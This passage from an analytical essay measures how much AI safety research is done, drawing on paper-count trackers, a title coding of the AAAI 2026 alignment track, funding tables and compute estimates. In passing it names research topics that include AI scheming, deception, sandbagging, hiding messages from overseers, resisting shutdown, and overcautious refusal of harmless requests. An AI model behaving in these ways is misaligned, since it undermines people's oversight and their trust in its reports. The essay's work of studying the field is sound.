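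| Partly about catastrophic risk | monitoring 53, multi-agent safety 45, policy and governance 26, strategy and forecasting 8 | 132 | 5.7% |
| Serves many purposes | interpretability 657, adversarial robustness 298, red-teaming 286, safeguards 199 | 1,440 | 61.9% |
| AI welfare | AI welfare 2 | 2 | 0.1% |

Agent foundations is mathematical theory about systems that pursue goals. Control is research on preventing harm from a model that may be working against its users. Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a fault, such as a hidden goal, so they can study it. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

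Alignment training has 457 papers, about one and a half times the 297 in the group closest to catastrophic risk. It would still be slightly ahead if all 132 papers in the "partly" row were counted in that group, which would then have 429. Over half of the 297 papers are about scalable oversight, and without them the group has 133 papers, or 5.7% of the total. Only 14 papers in eight years of proceedings are about control or model organisms, which are prominent subjects in the safety community.

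The 1,440 papers in the large mixed group could still change the order. An interpretability paper might look for signs of deception inside a model, or it might explain how a model does arithmetic. If one in nine of these papers concerned catastrophic risk, the total for that topic would rise by 160 to 457.

The 457 is also not an estimate of how many papers that use the word "alignment" are about preference tuning. Only papers that the tracker's LLM had already classed as safety got a subtopic, so a paper on a DPO variant with a better win rate is missing from the 457 if the LLM put it under "general capabilities". If only a third of preference-tuning papers were classed as safety, the three conferences accepted about 1,370 of them. The subtopic may also include training methods that don't use comparisons. The 19.6% is a share of safety papers, many of which never use the word "alignment".

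The tracker's summary of its results doesn't specify how it classifies a plain preference-tuning paper. The class names are ambiguous, since the safety class is described as "frontier & misalignment" but has "alignment training" as a subtopic. The LLM's published reasoning would settle the question. A quick test would be to look up 20 DPO variants that make no claim about safety, starting with "Spread Preference Annotation", which was submitted to ICLR 2025 under generative models.

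People who sort safety research by hand also include preference tuning, though not in the same proportion. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher in AI safety, lists RLHF as an example of teaching models human-aligned objectives and puts scalable oversight in a separate category. Arb Research's catalogue, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, divides the work more finely. Its *Black-box safety* page lists 16 papers on "iterative alignment" after a model's initial training and two on iterative alignment during that training. Its list of evaluations has 13 papers on deception, nine on sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming), seven on scheming, five on hiding messages in ordinary text and three on self-replication.

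Arb Research's catalogue therefore has 18 papers on iterative alignment and 37 on these evaluations, if no paper appears twice. The tracker has 457 on alignment training and 89 on dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception together. The categories don't match exactly, so the comparison is loose, but alignment papers outnumber the others by about five to one in the tracker and are outnumbered by about two to one in the catalogue. Selection probably explains most of the difference. The catalogue cannot be complete on post-training, where it lists 16 papers, because the tracker found hundreds on alignment training, but its 13 papers on deception may be a large part of what existed. Arb Research also includes blog posts, which the tracker leaves out.

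### Reviews coded by hand

Several teams have read the papers themselves instead of having an LLM sort them. The largest of these reviews, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), began with 34,213 papers from January 2019 to January 2024, mostly from conferences on machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,136, and inclusion and exclusion criteria then left 411 of them, about one in five.

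The researchers describe keeping any paper that contained at least one keyword, and their keywords include "model" and "evaluate". Nearly every machine learning abstract contains "model", so such a search would have kept far more than 6% of the papers. The actual search must have required a combination of keywords, and nobody could repeat it from the description.

Shen and colleagues manually excluded papers on entity alignment, cross-lingual alignment, domain alignment and image-text matching, which use older senses of the word. They also excluded research on the internal representations of neural networks and most work on robots, games, images and speech. They kept only papers that could answer at least one of six questions about human values and human-AI interaction. Their 411 papers are therefore a sample of research on people and language models, not of all work that uses "alignment"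 in the AI sense.

Thirteen researchers coded the papers, two to each paper, and the pairs agreed 78% of the time. That is close to the 75% agreement that ETO's annotators reached on whether an article was about safety, and like that figure it includes agreement by chance. The framework has four categories:

- what values people want AI to have, and how they express them
- how developers build those values into AI
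- how people learn to understand and criticise AI
- how people and societies change their behaviour in response to AI

The first two parts of Shen and colleagues' framework cover aligning AI with humans, and the other two cover what they call aligning humans with AI. A training course that teaches office workers when to distrust a chatbot would fit the framework, but it would be neither preference tuning nor catastrophic-risk research.

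Preference tuning falls under the first two categories, since labellers' rankings express values and training builds them into the model. Shen and colleagues found that most papers on specifying values relied on explicit feedback, and that machine learning and language-processing researchers mostly used ratings and rankings to train models. This is consistent with preference tuning being common in the literature. Catastrophic risk has no category of its own, though Shen and colleagues list existential risk as a challenge and include preventing AI from seeking power in their suggestions for future work. Their chart counts papers for each part of the framework, so it doesn't show either subject's share of the papers.

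*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, the review that kept 94 of 576 papers, concerned one phrase. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes a similar review of work on "value alignment". Its researchers began with 128 papers and added 44 of the 75 they inspected from the bibliographies, for a total of 172. They coded the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172, and the full text of 85. They categorized papers by form and concluded that the field consists largely of theory proposals, which argue for a way of thinking about the problem, and methodology papers, which develop a specific technique. These categories don't separate preference tuning from work on catastrophic risk, because a new kind of RLHF and a new way to stop a model from resisting shutdown would both be methodology papers.

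*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly 300 safety publications from language-processing conferences and workshops and sorts them by the languages they studied. None of these reviews examines how the literature divides between preference tuning and catastrophic risk.

### The 2026 alignment track at AAAI, coded by title

dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), a page in a bibliography of computer science, lists 106 papers in that conference's AI Alignment track. This table applies the sorting rule to their titles. Titles often omit the training data, so the table separates clear cases from possible ones. It comes from a single reading, and a second reader with the abstracts would certainly move some papers.

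| Result | Papers (short titles) | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning | AMaPO; CTPD; DETONATE; GEM; SharedRep-RLHF; SMPRO; Targeting Misalignment; When Human Preferences Flip; Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence; Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF | 10 | 9.4% |
| Catastrophic risk | FindTheFlaws; Confirmation Bias; Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization; LieCraft | 4 | 3.8% |
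| Possibly preference tuning | ALPHA; AURA; AdvBDGen; Align to Structure; The Alignment Game; CultureRL; EASE; HumorReject; Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack; Moral Change or Noise?; MoralReason; MRACL; Operationalizing Pluralistic Values; STAR-1; Switchable Safety Control; TAPO | 16 | 15.1% |
| Possibly catastrophic risk | Aligning Machiavellian Agents; Designing Incident Reporting Systems; Detecting Compute Structuring; Intrinsic Barriers; Polarity-Aware Probing; STACK; Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning | 7 | 6.6% |
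| Possibly either | Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends | 1 | 0.9% |
| Neither | all others | 68 | 64.2% |

Between 10 and 27 papers (9% to 25% of the track) are about preference tuning, and between 4 and 12 (4% to 11%) are about catastrophic risk.

Most of the doubtful papers raise the same questions as the hard cases. STAR-1, whose full title is "Safer Alignment of Reasoning LLMs with 1K Data", is preference tuning if the thousand items are comparisons between answers, but probably not if they are written examples. EASE, which concerns safety alignment for small language models, is unclear for the same reason. "Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning" could be about a model that becomes broadly harmful or one that merely refuses less often. "Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible" is about enforcing rules on computing power. It would count as catastrophic-risk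 research if it addresses the dangerous systems that such rules are meant to catch, but not if it treats enforcement as a general problem of regulation.

"Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization" is in the table as catastrophic-risk research because it is about a strong model learning from a weak supervisor. It might also count as preference tuning if the weak supervisor compares answers. No title clearly belongs in both categories.

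Most of the papers are about neither preference tuning nor catastrophic risk, although they were submitted to a track with "AI Alignment" in its name. This group has 68 papers even if every doubtful case is counted under one of the two subjects. Many are about jailbreaks, bias, privacy or explaining a model's decisions, which the track's call for papers covers or nearly covers. Others have little to do with alignment in any sense. MegaCoin tests colour perception in models that process images, EssayBench tests how well language models write Chinese essays, and another paper explains diagnoses of melanoma.

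The titles also allow a small test of the keyword count. The whole word "alignment" appears in 24 of the 106. Five of those 24 papers are clearly about preference tuning, and nine more may be. None is clearly about catastrophic risk, though two may be. Across all 106 papers, ten are clearly about preference tuning and four are clearly about catastrophic risk, so a title search for "alignment" would favour preference tuning more strongly than the track itself does. With only 24 titles, this is suggestive at best.

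AAAI grouped 50 of the papers into ten sessions of talks, which gives a partial check. Two sessions, with ten talks in total, were on preference-based methods. In the table, seven of those talks are clearly preference tuning, two are doubtful, and one, a study of where drivers and machines look when anticipating an accident, is neither. One session of five talks was on safety, oversight and governance of advanced AI. Only FindTheFlaws, a set of annotated errors for research on scalable oversight, is a clear case of catastrophic risk. Three others are doubtful, and the fifth, on manipulative design in chatbots, is neither. AAAI's organisers defined both categories more broadly than the rule does, but they also gave preference tuning more talks than catastrophic risk.

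### Is preference tuning alignment research?

Whether to count preference tuning at all matters more than any coding error. Someone who counts it could argue as follows.

1. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, or the values people hold.
2. Preference tuning moves a model's behaviour towards what people judge to be better.
3. Research that improves a method for reaching a goal is research on that goal.
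4. Therefore, research on preference tuning is alignment research.

Most papers use the definition in the first premise, but some people in the safety community would object that it leaves out the original concern about systems more capable than the people overseeing them. They considered that problem much harder than getting a chatbot to answer politely.

Critics direct most of their objections at the second premise. Judgements of which answer is better are not the same as intentions or values. Shen and colleagues list six possible goals of alignment, from following instructions to acting on human values, and note that people have preferences for things that harm them. The reward model can also misread the judgements it is trained on. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) identifies this mismatch as a key issue with RLHF, and reports that models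 tuned in the standard way often still produce discrimination, misinformation and unethical answers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training makes a model more likely to use its existing ability to refuse but leaves its harmful abilities in place, so an attack unlike those in the training data may bring them out. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) classes RLHF as domain adaptation (fitting a model to a particular kind of task) "rather than safety-guaranteeing method".

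Defenders can accept these objections, which show that preference tuning is an incomplete solution, because an incomplete solution to a problem is still work on that problem. Researchers who improve a treatment that fails half its patients are still doing medical research. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023), a philosophical paper, calls RLHF an effective solution to the technical side of value alignment for language models, "on the surface, at least". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls RLHF the foundational alignment technique of all the leading laboratories, but adds that researchers at those laboratories have criticised it.

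The third premise is harder to defend for some papers. A method that reaches the same result with half the computing power is an improvement, but it brings the model no closer to anyone's values. Most applied fields count such work anyway, because more efficient methods get wider use.

Someone who calls preference tuning product improvement could reply with a different argument.

1. The purpose of counting alignment research is to measure work that makes AI safer, beyond what makes it more capable.
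2. Scores on tests of human preference mostly reflect a model's general capability and the computing power spent on it.
3. Companies would pay for preference tuning anyway, because customers like products that answer well.
4. Therefore, preference tuning is product improvement and belongs in a different count.

The best evidence for the second premise is in *Safetywashing* (2024), which examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. It covers two popular tests of chat models: MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to conversational questions, and Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Scores on both correlate highly with capability and computing power, even compared with ordinary capability benchmarks. A higher win rate, which is nearly all that many preference-tuning papers report, is therefore poor evidence of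 progress on safety.

The correlation doesn't show that tuning adds only capability. Suppose three models have capability scores of 40, 60 and 80, and people rate their answers 20, 40 and 60. Tuning then raises each rating by 20 and leaves capability unchanged. The ratings still correlate perfectly with capability, although tuning produced the entire gain in ratings. Comparing models of different sizes mostly measures the differences between them, so isolating the effect of tuning requires comparing the same model before and after it.

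Comparisons of that kind often show capability falling. Alami and colleagues' models became safer but lost general ability, particularly in mathematics. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* notes that InstructGPT did worse than before on some public language tests, a loss that its developers reduced by mixing the original training text back in. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses the common name for such losses, the alignment tax. Product improvement doesn't usually make a product worse at mathematics. But these losses don't always make a model safer, since too much safety tuning can also make it refuse harmless requests that merely resemble harmful ones.

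*Safetywashing* also describes the reply that alignment is about "aimability", meaning whether a system can be pointed in the right direction, and not about how capable it is. The paper finds that many such distinctions make no difference in measurement. That is a fair criticism of the two benchmarks but less convincing as a claim about the methods, because the same tuning procedure can train a model to refuse or to comply, depending on which answers the labellers prefer. The model's general capability alone wouldn't determine which it learned to do.

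The third premise is probably true of tuning for helpfulness. It is less obviously true of safety tuning that somewhat reduces performance, though companies have legal and commercial reasons to avoid harmful answers. Either way, the premise is about who would fund the work, which doesn't change the subject of a paper on DPO.

The two arguments are compatible because their first premises set different tasks. Preference tuning is alignment research under the definition most papers use, but it is poor evidence of work on catastrophic risk. The choice of task greatly affects the totals. The AAAI track has between 14 and 38 papers if preference tuning is counted together with catastrophic risk, and between four and 12 if it is left out. The tracker has 754 papers with the alignment-training subtopic and 297 without it.

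## From paper counts to research effort

People count papers on alignment mostly because they want to know how much work goes into the problem. Research effort means the people, time, money and computing power spent on it, and a paper count measures none of these. Anyone who infers more effort from more papers relies on four premises:

1. The papers in the count are about the subject.
2. Work on the subject ends up as papers in the corpus.
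3. The average paper takes as much effort as it used to.
4. A paper's label shows which problem its authors were trying to solve.

A claim about growth can survive some error in the first three. If a third of the papers in a count are off topic every year, the growth rate is still right. Trouble comes when the errors change:

$$\text{growth in effort} = \text{growth in count} \times \frac{\text{change in precision} \times \text{change in effort per paper}}{\text{change in coverage}}$$

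Coverage is the fraction of all work on the subject that the count includes, and each change is the later value divided by the earlier one. The tracker found 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025, 15.5 times as many. Suppose precision stayed the same, the average paper took 25% less effort, and coverage rose from 10% to 20% because people who used to post on forums began submitting to conferences. Effort would then have grown 5.8-fold (15.5 × 0.75 ÷ 2). Both adjustments are invented, but neither is extreme, and together they reduce the growth factor by almost two-thirds.

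### Whether the papers are on the subject

Silva's study of ten conferences gives the best evidence on how precision changed, because it classified safety papers twice. A language model first screened all 69,290 papers and kept 3,172 as possibly about safety, with instructions to keep a paper when in doubt. A second pass then rated safety in each paper as a side note, a goal equal to another, or the main goal. Silva dropped the papers where safety was a side note, about three in ten, which left 2,182.

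The scores are fairly uncertain. A model from a different family gave the same score as the study's model 85% of the time, but most papers pass, so the two would often match by chance. One of the paper's two authors read 34 papers on which the models differed on this score and agreed with the study's model on 29.

The confirmed papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, a 38-fold increase. According to Silva, the share of screened papers followed the same curve but was 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher. A gap of that size matters a great deal when the true share is small. If the gap was 1.5 points, the screen selected about 2% of papers in 2020, and only a quarter of those passed the second test. In 2025 it selected about 7.9%, and four-fifths passed. The screened count would then have grown only about 11-fold.

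Measured growth is even smaller under a broader definition. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected risks of AI, reports about 600 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2022 (9% of the total) and over 2,000 in 2025 (12%). The count a little more than tripled, but the share rose by only a third, compared with a 6.3-fold rise in the tracker's data for the same years. *Brainrot* also reports that generative AI went from about 15% of papers to about 50%. Safety research could therefore appear to be falling behind the technology it studies under the broad definition, but catching up in the tracker's data.

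### Work that never becomes a conference paper

Suppose six people at an AI company spend three months testing a new model for dangerous capabilities. They describe the results in the system card, the report a company publishes about a model when releasing it. Their 18 person-months of work add nothing to the tracker, which covers only papers accepted at three conferences. If the company doesn't publish the results, the work is missing from every other count too.

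When ETO first published its 2% figure, it warned that its totals omit non-public research and articles published only in Chinese. The news site Semafor reported the figure in April 2024 and observed that OpenAI did not appear as a major contributor. It also claimed that big technology companies had been publishing fewer papers since ChatGPT and keeping most breakthroughs private, but it gave no numbers.

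*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared generative AI papers from leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classified 255 of the companies' 1,272 papers (20%) as safety and reliability research, compared with 438 of the universities' 3,140 (14%). The companies' safety papers were mostly about testing and alignment, and few covered what happens after a product's release.

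The 20% doesn't measure the companies' share of effort, because companies choose what to publish. A laboratory with 100 projects, ten of them on safety, might publish all ten, since they reveal little to competitors and help its reputation, and 40 of the other 90. Safety would then be 20% of its papers but 10% of its projects. If the laboratory later became more secretive and published only ten of the other 90, safety would rise to half its papers while remaining 10% of its projects.

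In the alignment collection that Kirchner and colleagues made in 2022, posts on the Alignment Forum outnumbered preprints three to one. Some of the people who wrote those posts have probably since moved to publishing at conferences, or been joined by colleagues who publish there. That would have raised coverage, so the paper count would overstate the growth in effort. Corporate secrecy lowers coverage and makes the count understate that growth. Nobody has measured either change, so even the direction of the overall error is unknown.

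### How much effort goes into a paper

Submissions to ICLR quadrupled in three years, from 4,955 for the 2023 conference to 19,814 for 2026. The table's submission counts and rates come from Paper Copilot, and the yearly changes are calculated from them.

| ICLR | Submissions | Change on the year before | Accepted | Rejected without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,594 | +64% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
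| 2021 | 3,014 | +16% | 28.5% | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 3,422 | +14% | 32.0% | 0.8% |
| 2023 | 4,955 | +45% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 7,304 | +47% | 30.9% | 0.7% |
| 2025 | 11,672 | +60% | 31.7% | 1.3% |
| 2026 | 19,814 | +70% | 27.0% | 4.6% |

Language models that help people write can't explain all of this growth. Researchers submitted papers to ICLR 2023 in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and submissions still rose by 45%. The increase for ICLR 2020 was larger.

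The last column is more suspicious. In its account of the 2026 review process, ICLR says that many submissions cited publications that do not exist, which is typical of careless language model use. The organisers ran software to find such references, had at least three people check each flagged paper, and rejected the confirmed cases. They say this partly explains the high rejection rate. Because the software is new, some of the rise may be due to closer checking.

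Peer review doesn't keep effort per paper constant either. ICLR has accepted between 26% and 32% of submissions every year since 2020, so when more papers come in, more get accepted, whether or not the average paper took as long to write as before.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how much language models speed up writing. It covers 2.1 million preprints posted to three repositories between January 2018 and June 2024. The researchers trained a detector on abstracts from before 2023 and on language model rewrites of them. They counted an author as an adopter from the first preprint that showed signs of language model use. They then compared how adopters' posting rates changed after adoption with the rates of similar authors who showed no such signs. Adopters posted 36% more preprints on arXiv, 53% more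 on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social science and law).

Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. Their method identifies adopters only in months when they post something, so a researcher who happens to be having a productive year is more likely to look like an adopter at the start of that year. They also left out core AI fields, so that the boom in AI research would not be mistaken for an effect of the tools. The figures are therefore only a guide to what happened in machine learning.

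Some evidence suggests that machine learning was affected at least as much. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) covers 1.1 million papers up to September 2024 and estimates that machine-modified text grew most and fastest in computer science. Its estimates were higher for shorter papers, crowded research areas, and first authors who post preprints often. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) reports that authors whose use of AI-generated text rose more also increased their publications more.

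If every author of a safety paper in 2025 produced 36% more papers from the same hours, and no author did in 2022, the tracker's 15.5-fold growth in papers corresponds to 11.4-fold growth in effort. The largest effect that Kusumegi and colleagues found for any group was 89%, among biologists with Asian names at Asian institutions, which would still leave 8.2-fold growth. Faster writing alone can't account for the rise in safety papers, unless the tools of 2025 saved far more time than those of 2024. They may have, since newer systems also write code and run experiments.

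Effort per paper can also rise. The InstructGPT paper needed about 40 contractors to judge outputs, while a paper on a new way to trick a chatbot might need one student and a small budget for model access, yet each counts as one paper. If safety research moved towards experiments that train large models, the average paper became more expensive even as it became quicker to write.

A topic's share of papers is a safer measure than its count when writing tools reduce the effort per paper. If the tools reduce effort equally for all topics, the effect cancels out when the topic's count is divided by the total, and the 6.3-fold growth in the tracker's share is unaffected. The share is distorted if some topics benefit more than others. For example, a paper that tests prompts on existing chatbots is easier to speed up than one that needs a robot.

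### Labels and motives

Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva confirmed, 37% have abstracts that describe no harm of any kind. The abstracts of 246 papers (11%) mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers in the same study. The 11% excludes abstracts that mention only catastrophic risk or "harmful content" in general, so it understates how many authors had some danger in mind.

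Researchers may have a harm in mind that their abstract doesn't mention. Someone who studies how a language model stores facts may hope to detect deception one day, want to make the model more accurate, or just be curious, and the abstract could be the same in all three cases. Interpretability is the largest subject in both Silva's data and the tracker's, so this ambiguity affects a large part of the total.

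Silva goes further and argues that the catastrophic risks used to justify the field in public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together account for 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%. The tracker has 101 papers under the same four headings, or 4.3% of its 2,328, although both projects used DeepSeek models and very similar lists of subtopics. Part of the gap could be because the tracker includes 2026, when such work may have been more common.

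The rest probably comes from how the models assigned subtopics. Silva's model had to pick one main subtopic for each paper. A paper that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity could go under interpretability, and a paper on getting chemical weapons advice out of a chatbot could go under red-teaming. The 28 is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate. Either way, most papers in the safety class are not mainly about these four subjects, so a rise in the class is weak evidence of a rise in work on them.

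### Staff and authors

A direct way to measure effort is to count the people. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the equivalent of 1,100 full-time people worked on AI safety, up from 400 in his estimate for 2022. Two people working half-time count as one in both figures.

The total combines technical staff, which doubled from 300 to 600, with policy, governance and advocacy staff, which grew from 100 to 500. Policy staff rarely submit papers to ICLR, so the tracker's 15.5-fold growth in papers should be compared only with the growth in technical staff.

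McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the staff of each from its website. The technical list gives one staff figure for each of 70 organisations, including 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The organisations founded by 2022 add up to 386 people, which would make the growth to 604 in 2025 only 1.6-fold. The true growth was probably higher, because this calculation assumes that those organisations were already at their present size in 2022.

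Readers of the post disputed its figures. The post lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but a member of the center put its technical staff at about 18 and said that many Chinese groups were missing. He also argued that the post estimates the number of people at AI safety organisations and leaves out academics who do the work without calling it AI safety. McAleese agreed. Someone at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 non-technical staff thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks of very advanced AI.

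The number of safety papers has grown much faster than the number of technical staff. In 2022 there were 48 safety papers for 300 technical staff, or one for every six people. In 2025 there were 744 for about 600, or more than one each. Staff at these organisations can't have become nearly eight times as productive in three years, so other people must have written most of the additional papers.

To find those people, the tracker's creators searched the first pages and acknowledgements of the safety papers for names from a list of known safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, then had a language model check each match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a confirmed match. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could get had one (16%).

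The 2019 share of 56% is based on only nine papers, too few to support a comparison with 16% in 2026. With three linked papers instead of five, the 2019 share would have been 33%. Pooling the years in between gives a more reliable baseline. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers from all years have a verified link to a listed organisation or funder. Excluding 2019 and 2026 leaves about 445 of 1,340, or 33%, for 2020 to 2025. If the creators used the same test for both figures, the share halved in 2026. They also estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which would make every year's share slightly too low but hardly change the trend.

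The ranking of organisations depends on how papers are credited. If each paper is credited only to the organisation presumed to have led it, the top three are MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with mentors (48 papers), Mila, a research institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind (42). The list's creators admit that their method was too generous to Mila. If a paper is credited to every organisation with an affiliated author, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Laboratory staff are therefore often co-authors or mentors on papers led elsewhere, and counting papers by lead organisation may understate their contribution.

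The other 804 papers from 2026 have no known link. Nobody knows how much time their authors spent, but it could be a lot. If, as a guess, each paper had four authors who each spent six weeks on it, it took 24 weeks of work. The 804 papers would then represent some 400 years of full-time work, two-thirds as much as the technical staff on McAleese's list does in a year. Staff counts include none of this work. Unlike most dedicated researchers, many of these authors may also leave the subject after one paper.

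### Money

Funding pays for all the inputs to research, which *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists as staff, computing power, equipment and office space. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, estimates what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
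| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Four smaller funders | 16 | 50 |
| Total (calculated) | 541 | 1,780 |

The total more than triples in one year, but the 2026 column is partly guesswork. The Longview figure is twice what Longview had moved by June. Some money is counted twice because one funder gave it to another. The grants pay for policy work, advocacy and training courses as well as research, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biosecurity and cybersecurity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund row is probably a little too high. The bulletin gives $35 million, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the 89 organisations that the fund recommended in 2025 and put about 86% of the fund's roughly $34 million, or about $29 million, under AI.

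Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, provided about three-quarters of the 2025 total. It is also the funder that safety papers credit most often, with 120 papers acknowledging it according to the tracker, compared with 10 for the next funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. But those 120 are only about 5% of the safety papers, so most of the papers are by people paid by another source, usually a university or a company.

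Grants also take time to produce papers. A laboratory that receives money in mid-2026 may hire in the autumn and submit its first results in 2027. Paper counts for 2026 therefore reflect funding decisions from 2024 and 2025, and would not yet show the expected increase.

Paper counts are nearly the only available evidence of safety research effort in China. Concordia AI, a Beijing group that follows Chinese safety research, counted about 36 frontier safety papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes found no figures for how much money reaches independent researchers. Two months are weak evidence of a trend, because researchers post preprints in bursts around conference deadlines.

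### Computing power

Companies have recently begun to publish how much computing power they use for safety. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories report how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

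The 6% is a company's estimate of its own spending, under its own definition of safety, for a single week. A large training run could lower the share for a month without any cut to safety work. The estimate also leaves out staff, and some safety research needs many people and few chips. Still, it directly measures effort inside a company, which no count of papers does. If several companies made such an estimate every month, it would be more useful than most of the figures in this field.

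OpenAI has published a figure for its new safety monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported in August that the company had paused some frontier training and said the monitoring needed about 20% extra compute. If a job needs 100 units and monitoring adds 20, monitoring uses a sixth of the total. This share can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%, because monitoring is part of operating safely and need not involve any research. Monitoring may still be a large part of OpenAI's safety spending, and it produces no papers.

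Compute also makes research effort harder to measure. For the same week in July, Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of its research compute. As AI systems do more of the work, a laboratory could write more safety papers with the same staff by spending more on chips. Staff counts would miss that extra effort, and paper counts would reflect it only if the work was published.

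### The 2% figure in public argument

The best-known use of a paper count to measure effort is the claim that about 2% of AI research concerns safety. When Semafor reported ETO's estimate, it wrote that there appeared to be "more talk about safety than hard data". It also reported that safety made up 5% of American authors' AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1% of Chinese authors' papers.

The figure reached a wider audience through *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 25 researchers, including two of the most cited people in the field. The paper, which *Science* published in 2024, states that "only an estimated 1-3% of AI publications are on safety", citing ETO's almanac and an earlier study of research clusters from its parent centre. The preceding sentence says that humanity is pouring vast resources into making AI more powerful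 and far less into making it safe, so the paper is using a share of publications as evidence about resources. It later calls on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

The 2% figure supports the modest claim that safety was a small part of the world's published AI research between 2017 and 2022, even under ETO's broad definition. That definition fits this argument fairly well, since Bengio and colleagues' list of neglected problems includes robustness, interpretability and bias.

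That share is of all published AI research, from every kind of institution, so it does not show how companies spend their budgets. Among generative AI papers from leading companies, 20% were on safety and reliability, ten times the share in all AI research. At Anthropic, safety used 6% of research compute in one week. None of these three numbers is a share of a budget, so none can be compared directly with the one-third target.

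The share of papers also doesn't measure how much attention the work gets. ETO found that safety articles averaged 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. On those averages, the 2% of articles about safety would have received about 4% of the citations.

The 2% figure is also old. A speaker who quotes it in 2026 is describing a period that ended around the release of ChatGPT, before most of the growth in the tracker's counts.

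Semafor's reporter drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same estimate. He thought 30,000 safety papers in about five years was a significant number for such a young technology, and asked how many papers on car safety anyone had written before the Model T. Both readings fit the data. The disagreement is about how much safety research there should be, which depends on how dangerous one expects AI to become and how much of that danger research can remove.
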